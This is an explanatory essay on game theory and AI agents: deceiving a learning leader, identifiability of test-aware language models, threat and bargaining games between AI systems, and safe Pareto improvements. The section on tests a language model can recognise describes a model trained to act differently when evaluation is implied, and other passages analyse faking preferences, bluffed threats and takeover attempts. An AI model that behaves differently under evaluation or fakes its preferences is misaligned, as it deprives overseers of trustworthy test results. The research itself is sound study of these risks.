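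A tester can get round this by raising the stakes of the test, so that the Responder loses more by faking. If the pot in the test were three times as large as the later one, and the Responder's dislike of an unfair share grew in proportion, a low-F Responder would lose 0.15 by faking and gain at most 0.10, so it would accept. However, the tester would have to put three times as much at risk, and would lose it all if the Responder really did dislike unfairness.

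There are signs of similar behaviour when Abbink and colleagues let Proposers see each response. These Proposers seem to have used unequal offers as tests. Half of them made one in the first round, compared with 29 per cent of those who would get no feedback. Rejections influenced them. They switched to an equal offer after 44.3 per cent of rejections, but after only 11.4 per cent of acceptances. Responders also rejected more offers when Proposers could learn from it. No pair met twice, so the benefit went to other Responders. A Responder protecting their own future offers would have had a stronger motive to reject.

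### Deceiving an observer that learns

A Responder in Clifton's game can gain only a little by faking, because the two models are close together. *Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games* (Birmpas, Gan and colleagues, 2020) studies how much an agent could gain in general. In a Stackelberg game, a leader commits to a strategy, which may be random, and a follower sees the commitment and responds. In the paper, the leader knows its own payoffs but has to learn the follower's by observing how the follower responds.

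In their two-by-two example, the follower's payoff from one of its actions is a number α between 0 and 1. The table shows the game for α = 0.1, with the leader's payoff first in each cell.

| | Follower plays Left | Follower plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| Leader plays Up | 1, 0 | 0, 0.1 |
| Leader plays Down | 0, 1 | 0, 0.1 |

Suppose the leader commits to playing Up with probability x. The follower expects 1 − x from Left and 0.1 from Right, so it plays Left as long as x is at most 0.9. (In this model, an indifferent follower does what the leader prefers.) The leader earns x if the follower plays Left and nothing if it plays Right. A leader that knows the follower's payoffs therefore chooses x = 0.9, which gives the leader 0.9 and the follower 0.1.

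Now suppose the leader learns by trying different values of x, and the follower responds as if α were 1. The follower plays Right whenever x is above 0, so the leader concludes that the follower will play Left only if the leader never plays Up. If the leader then commits to x = 0, the follower plays Left. By pretending, the follower has raised its payoff from 0.1 to 1 and reduced the leader's from 0.9 to 0.

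The flaw in this plan is that a leader that believes α is 1 expects to get 0 whatever it does, so it has no particular reason to choose x = 0. The follower can fix this by pretending that α is 0.99. The leader's best choice is then x = 0.01, which gives the leader 0.01 and the follower 0.99.

The deception lowers the follower's payoff only while the leader is learning. When the leader tries x = 0.5, for example, the follower plays Right and gets 0.1, although Left would have given it 0.5. Once the leader has settled on x = 0.01, Left is the best response under both the real and the pretended payoffs, so the follower no longer has to act against its own interests.

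Birmpas and colleagues prove that a follower, by responding as if it had different payoffs, can bring about any outcome that gives the leader at least its maximin payoff, which is the most the leader can guarantee itself whatever the follower does. The follower cannot push the leader below that level. They also show that the follower can efficiently compute which false payoffs to use. Because its responses all fit a single set of payoffs, they are identical to those of an honest follower with those payoffs, so the leader cannot expose the deception by asking more questions.

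The maximin limit may offer little protection. It is 0 in the example, and it is also 0 for the Proposer in an ultimatum game because a Responder could reject every offer. A Responder that could convincingly imitate any preferences might therefore get almost the whole pot.

This worst case requires the follower to know the leader's payoffs and the leader to take the follower's responses at face value. A leader might suspect a trick if it had good reason to think that α is rarely as high as 0.99, but that reason would have to come from its prior. Birmpas and colleagues mention another defence from earlier work, in which the leader commits in advance to a rule for how to treat a follower with each possible set of payoffs. They expect the best rule to be very hard to compute when the follower can imitate any payoffs.

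### Agents that want to be understood

Some agents benefit from having their preferences understood. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed in 2016, a person and a machine both try to maximise the person's reward, but only the person knows what it is. The person therefore has a reason to act in ways that reveal their preferences, even if that means giving up some immediate reward. For example, someone who likes a particular road might take it when a shorter one is open, so that the machine can tell that they had an alternative.

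The same idea could help two AI systems that have compatible aims but cannot tell what the other wants. Each would gain by choosing actions that rule out wrong explanations of its behaviour. This is less useful where interests conflict, because a low-F Responder can copy any demonstration if it expects to gain more than it gives up. An honest Responder then needs some form of verified disclosure, or a signal that a low-F Responder would lose more than it gains by copying. Even when both agents are fully cooperative, the observer has to assume something about how the other plans, since more behaviour may not resolve ambiguity about its rationality.

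### Tests that a language model can recognise

Developers face a similar problem when they test a language model before releasing it. *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) treats this as a question of identifiability. Each hypothesis about the model describes how it would behave in every possible situation, and the data are its responses during the test. The model may detect signs that it is being tested, such as regularities in the prompts, and these may affect its behaviour.

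Santos-Grueiro's main theorem makes three assumptions:

- The tester observes behaviour in only a finite set of situations.
- The hypotheses include some in which behaviour depends on signs of being tested.
- At least two hypotheses agree in every situation the tester observes and differ in some other situation.

So no test confined to the observed situations can tell those two hypotheses apart. The proof is short because the third assumption already contains most of the conclusion. Santos-Grueiro presents the theorem as conditional, and it does not imply that any particular model behaves differently when nobody is testing it. How much the theorem matters depends on how plausible the rival hypotheses are for a real model, which is again a question about priors.

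In one of Santos-Grueiro's examples, a simulated agent has to cross a bridge over lava. All 1,000 test layouts have guardrails along the bridge, but only half of the later layouts do. Three agents would pass the test: one that always avoids the lava, one that cannot find its way without guardrails, and one that takes a dangerous shortcut whenever guardrails are scarce. The second agent lacks a skill and the third has a different goal, but their test results are the same.

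Santos-Grueiro also trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, to comply when a prompt made the evaluation explicit and to behave differently when the prompt only implied it. This shows that ordinary fine-tuning can produce such a model, but not how often it does so unintentionally.

The paper also gives a result more useful to testers, a limit on how much a model's behaviour can differ between a test and real use. Suppose the two situations are equally likely, and let L be the information, in nats, that the model's observations provide about which one it is in. The probability of any action can then differ between them by at most √(2L). If L is 0.005, the difference is at most 10 percentage points. If the observations always reveal which situation the model is in, L is about 0.69 and the bound is above 1, so it doesn't limit the difference.

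The bound gives testers a reason to make their tests as realistic as possible, but some situations are hard to imitate. A Proposer that wants to know how a Responder will behave in a final, very high-stakes deal would have to stage one convincingly. If it tests the Responder with a small sum instead, the size of the sum is a sign that the real deal is still to come.

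## Keeping a misreading from ending in conflict

A Proposer that misreads a Responder in the ultimatum game loses the pot. Misreading a threat can do much more harm. *Equilibrium and prior selection problems in multipolar deployment* (Clifton, 2020) describes a game between two AI systems in which a Threatener demands resources and warns of serious harm if the Target refuses. Some Threateners have made a binding commitment to carry out the threat if refused. Others are bluffing, and the Target cannot tell which kind it faces. The worst outcome for both sides is that the Threatener carries out the threat.

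The Target compares the certain cost of yielding with the harm it expects from refusing. It yields if

credence that the Threatener is committed > cost of yielding / damage threatened.

A committed Threatener makes the threat only if it expects the Target to yield, so its decision depends on what it thinks the Target's credence is.

In a constructed example, the Target would lose 2 by yielding and 10 if it refused and the Threatener carried out the threat. The Target therefore yields if its credence that the threat will be carried out is above 0.2. Its actual credence is 0.1, so its expected loss from refusing is only 1, and it will refuse. The Threatener thinks the Target's credence is 0.3, which would make that expected loss 3. It expects the Target to yield, so it commits itself and makes the threat. The Target refuses, and the Threatener carries out the threat.

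The Target need not have made any mistake. If one Threatener in ten really is committed, 0.1 is the correct credence and refusing is the best choice. The Threatener is wrong about the Target's credence, which is dangerous only when the Threatener overestimates that credence. If the Threatener thought it was 0.1 when it was actually 0.3, it would make no threat, although the Target would have yielded.

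Past behaviour may not correct such a mistake. If earlier Targets always yielded, no Threatener ever had to act on a threat, so bluffers and committed Threateners have the same record. The Target's credence that the Threatener is committed therefore stays at its prior. The Threatener may be equally unable to infer the Target's credence. Suppose the Target has faced only demands that cost it a twentieth of the damage threatened, and has always yielded. The Threatener can infer that the Target's credence is above 0.05, but not whether it is 0.1 or 0.3. Only a larger demand would distinguish the two, and the Threatener would have to make a real threat to test this.

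Clifton calls this the prior selection problem. The standard models of bargaining with private information assume a common prior, which all parties share and know they share. A common prior prevents the disaster in this game, because the Threatener makes no threat if both sides use 0.1, and the Target yields if both use 0.3. But Clifton sees no reason to expect AI systems from different developers to arrive at the same prior, since many priors are reasonable and the data do little to narrow them down.

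### War with a common prior

The common prior works here because the Threatener is uncertain only about the Target's credence. Once it knows that, it can predict the Target's reply exactly. Real disputes are rarely so simple. In *Rationalist explanations for war* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon showed how rational states can fight even though war is wasteful. They may be unwilling to reveal private information about their strength or resolve. They may also be unable to promise credibly not to attack later, so a state can have reason to strike a rival before the rival grows stronger.

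DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, illustrate the problem of private information with two countries disputing territory. Country 1 proposes a division, and country 2 accepts it or goes to war. Only country 2 knows whether its army is strong or weak.

As a made-up example, suppose the territory is worth 1 and each side loses 0.1 if they fight. Country 2 would win with probability 0.7 if it is strong and 0.3 if it is weak. A strong country 2 therefore accepts no less than 0.6, while a weak one accepts 0.2. Offering 0.6 leaves country 1 with 0.4. Offering 0.2 leaves it with 0.8 if country 2 is weak, but leads to a war worth 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 to country 1 if country 2 is strong.

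If both sides know that the chance of a strong army is one in five, the low offer is worth 0.68 on average and country 1 makes it. War follows one time in five, even though the prior is shared and correct, as it could also have been when the Proposer gambled on a low offer in the ultimatum game. A common prior removes conflicts that come from disagreement about probabilities, but not those that come from private information.

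### Agreeing on priors in advance

Clifton suggests several ways developers could coordinate. They could build a single agent together, or agree on the full design of their separate agents. A less demanding option is to agree only on how their agents will form probabilities in dangerous encounters.

Clifton proposes that the developers agree on a loss function, which measures how badly a credence fits the data that both agents can see. Both agents would then use the credence with the lowest loss. They could not just average their reported credences, because the Target would understate its own to make yielding look less likely.

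This rule runs into the identifiability problem. If the data cannot distinguish bluffers from committed Threateners, many credences fit equally well, so the developers also have to choose a prior to break the tie. In the threat game, any shared credence would prevent the harm, even an inaccurate one, but its value also determines who gets the resources. In the constructed example, the Threatener gets what it wants if the shared credence is just above 0.2 and nothing if it is just below. Developers who expect to be on opposite sides would therefore have to bargain over the prior, although they could at least do so before anyone had made a threat.

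In the comments on Clifton's 2020 post, a commenter who writes the Alignment Newsletter, a digest of AI safety research, objected that priors are only part of the wider problem that an agent does not know who its partner is. Clifton agreed, but replied that developers can in theory design their agents to know this. The commenter answered that developers who could coordinate so closely would simply deploy one agent.

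That answer is a strong objection to coordinating every detail of two agents, but a weaker one to a limited agreement. Rival companies that are unwilling to merge their systems might accept a common procedure for a few dangerous situations. They would still have to recognise those situations in advance and check that the other side's agent followed the procedure.

The newsletter's author also worried that thinking in terms of priors and equilibria encourages solutions that work only for ideal reasoners. Clifton argued in defence that the formal treatment shows the problem remains even for ideal reasoners, which people who trust Bayesian reasoning to solve everything might otherwise miss.

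### Building a shared model of the game

Two agents may disagree about what game they are playing, not just about a single probability. *Collaborative game specification* (Clifton, 2021) proposes that agents report their models of the game to each other, combine them into one, and use the combined model to reach an agreement.

His example is a noisy version of Chicken, a game in which each player can hold firm or give way. Each would like the other to give way, and both do badly if neither does. The agents see the payoffs with random errors, as if they had estimated them from data in different ways. By default, each agent works out which player should give way to maximise the total payoff, and acts accordingly. A quarter of the time, each concludes that the other should give way, so both hold firm.

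Under collaborative game specification, the agents average their reported payoffs and play the best outcome of the averaged game. Each agent has a reason to exaggerate how much it gains by holding firm, because if both accepted every report, the one that exaggerated more would tend to get its way. Each therefore refuses to average the reports when they are too far apart. An agent that exaggerates then risks sending both back to their default strategies, which may clash.

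This safeguard sometimes makes honest agents refuse too, because their estimates can differ widely by chance. Estimates that far apart usually favour different outcomes, so the agents tend to refuse in cases where their default strategies would fail. Clifton concludes that agents that cannot verify each other's reports will sometimes fail to agree even in equilibrium. He set the cut-off for this example by trial and error, so the example does not show how often real systems would refuse.

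Agreeing on a model does not guarantee peace. War may still happen in equilibrium under the shared model, as in the territorial dispute. The model may also be wrong. Clifton gives the example of agents that underestimate the chance of a false alarm about a nuclear launch and so put their weapons on sensitive triggers. Collaborative game specification also requires developers to train their agents to use compatible versions of it.

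### Disclosing private information on conditions

If country 2 is strong, it could try to avoid war by inviting inspectors to see its army. In many settings, being able to prove such facts is enough to get parties to disclose them. The strongest parties reveal their strength, observers assume that the rest are weaker, and the strongest of those remaining then have a reason to reveal theirs. Eventually observers can learn almost as much from a party's silence as from its disclosure.

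DiGiovanni and Clifton's constructed example shows how this process can fail. Country 2 has a weak point in one of two locations. Inspectors who assessed its army would also learn which location, and country 1 could then attack the weak point. A strong country 2 gets 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6 from war, and if it revealed its strength, country 1 would need to offer only 0.6. Country 2 would gain nothing from inspection and would be exposed to attack, so it refuses inspection and the countries fight.

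The proposed solution is to make disclosure conditional. Each party chooses a device, such as a computer program, that can examine the other party's device. If the other device is the one they agreed on, the party's own device reveals its owner's private information and carries out the agreed action. Otherwise, it reveals nothing and punishes the other party. For example, country 2 could admit inspectors only if country 1's device ruled out an attack on the weak point and offered country 2, if strong, a share of, say, 0.65. That would leave country 1 with 0.35, compared with 0.2 from war, so both sides would gain.

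DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that such devices can support a set of payoffs in equilibrium under two conditions:

- The payoffs are feasible, meaning that some joint plan of action would produce them.
- Each party gets at least as much as it could secure for itself if the others shared their information, hid it from that party and punished it as severely as possible. This must hold whatever the party's own private information is.

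The theorem also makes the strong assumptions that nobody can fake a disclosure, that every device can examine the others and bind its owner, and that the parties start with a common prior. Under them, a peaceful equilibrium exists, but there may be many others, and the parties still have to choose the same one. DiGiovanni and Clifton acknowledged in 2023 that neither human institutions nor AI systems were transparent enough. Separately trained neural networks might be unable to read each other's commitments unless their developers had planned for it.

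Inspecting an agent's program, if it were possible, could provide evidence that behaviour does not. Whether a Threatener is committed depends on what it would do in a situation that may never have arisen, so its program could show this even if its record could not. Preferences would be harder to establish, because even a complete policy does not determine them.

### Making conflict less destructive

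A safe Pareto improvement is a change to how agents play a game that leaves every party at least as well off as under their default strategies, however those strategies would have turned out. For example, two parties on the brink of war over a territory could avoid fighting by holding a lottery for it, with each side's chance of winning equal to its chance of winning the war.

A related idea is the surrogate goal, which Caspar Oesterheld and Tobias Baumann developed at the Center on Long-Term Risk. A Target might adopt the extra goal that nobody presses a certain harmless button. It would then respond to threats to press the button as it does to threats against its original goals. If the Threatener also loses less by pressing the button than by doing real harm, it has a reason to threaten to press the button instead. In the constructed threat game, the same misjudgement would then lead the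 Threatener to press the button instead of doing damage of 10.

This approach does not require the Target to know whether the Threatener is bluffing. The Center on Long-Term Risk notes in its overview that an agent can conclude that a safe Pareto improvement is better than its default policy without assigning probabilities to future encounters. This makes the approach attractive when past behaviour does not determine those probabilities.

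*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) shows how programs that can read each other's code could use the idea. Two AI assistants have to agree on one of three slots for a meeting between the people they represent. The payoffs are 3 and 1 for the first slot, 1 and 3 for the second, and 1 each for the third. If the assistants choose different slots, there is no meeting and both get 0. If each assistant expects the other's program to give way to a firm demand, both insist on their favourite slot and get nothing, even though they can read each other's code.

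A renegotiation program first works out what would happen if both sides used their default programs. If the two sides' renegotiation programs propose the same improvement on that result, they carry it out. Otherwise, they keep to the defaults. Here they could replace the failed meeting with one in the third slot, which would give each side 1, as much as it would have got by giving in completely.

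This kind of improvement does not always prevent conflict. *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (DiGiovanni, 2026), which sets out the Center's current plans, describes two agents bargaining over the values of a successor AI. One demands half of the influence over those values. The other demands 80 per cent and will trigger a doomsday device if refused. Renegotiation programs could keep both demands but have each side try to take over without using a doomsday device, so the agents would still fight but cause less destruction.

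The main requirement is credible transparency. Each agent must be able to check both what the other's program does and what it would have done if the agent had refused to renegotiate. Otherwise, the agent might worry that its willingness to accept a milder outcome would invite higher demands. For instance, the other side might demand 60 per cent of a resource if it counts on renegotiation, but only 50 per cent if it knows the agent will refuse. An agent that anticipates this may refuse to renegotiate.

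An agent also needs probabilities to decide whether to adopt such a program. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé prove that players will be willing to renegotiate, but they assume each player is certain that the others won't punish it for being willing. DiGiovanni defends a version of that assumption on the grounds that an agent can offer a milder outcome only to those who don't bargain harder against it, so anyone who does loses the offer. But he accepts that agents might respond to a crude sign, such as whether the other side renegotiates at all, instead of examining the details of its program. The parties might also insist on different improvements, which would recreate the original bargaining problem. The 2024 proof also assumes that both players know the payoffs, which an observer with only a record of behaviour may not.

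DiGiovanni expects advanced AI systems to use safe Pareto improvements by default, but warns that early decisions could make this impossible. For example, developers might forbid an AI from changing its values without human approval. If a war killed everyone who could give that approval, the AI could not adopt a surrogate goal. Preserving the option looks easier to justify than relying on it, because preserving it requires less agreement about which improvement the agents should eventually use.

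### Why capable agents might not look first

Suppose two AI systems, Alice and Bob, have overcome the problem of private information and can make credible commitments that depend on each other's programs. DiGiovanni (2026) argues in *Taboo "equilibrium"* that they might still make incompatible demands.

Bob could avoid a clash by reading Alice's program before he chooses his own. But if he reads it, he is probably willing to adapt to what he finds, so Alice has a reason to write a program that demands more from anyone who has read it. The same problem arises if Bob's program lowers its demand when the two demands conflict, because Alice's program can check for that feature and demand more when it finds it.

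Suppose, again with constructed numbers, that Bob would get 40 per cent of a resource if he looked first. If he commits to demanding 60 per cent without looking, he thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that Alice's demand will be compatible, and he expects to get nothing if it is not. He therefore expects to get 48 per cent on average by committing, so he does not look. If Alice reasons the same way, both demand 60 per cent and end up in conflict.

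DiGiovanni does not claim that such failures are inevitable, or that risking a costly conflict is rational. Bob might prefer to look if he were less confident or had more to lose. In the constructed case, he would look if he put the chance of compatible demands below two thirds. He would also have less reason to commit blindly if he knew that Alice reasoned exactly as he did. But two agents can share a theory of rational choice and still differ in how they model the problem or which evidence they notice.

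One objection is that rational agents should learn to predict each other. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved in *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium* (1993) that players in a repeated game who update their beliefs by Bayes' rule eventually predict each other's play accurately, as long as their priors don't rule out what actually happens. Their behaviour then approaches a Nash equilibrium. AI systems that had bargained with one another many times might therefore avoid incompatible demands.

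DiGiovanni replies that they need to predict each other in the bargain they now face. Bob's past decisions depended on what he believed about other agents at the time, and he has since revised those beliefs. The earlier encounters may also have had much lower stakes, or taken place where institutions could restrain the parties. Alice has to extrapolate from them to a new and more dangerous setting, and several ways of doing so may fit the data equally well.

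We cannot infer from this reply how often prediction would fail. Agents that had already bargained repeatedly over similar stakes would be in a much better position than strangers, and Kalai and Lehrer's result would be more relevant to them. But agents facing their first such bargain would lack that experience, and a serious conflict might leave them no chance to learn from it.
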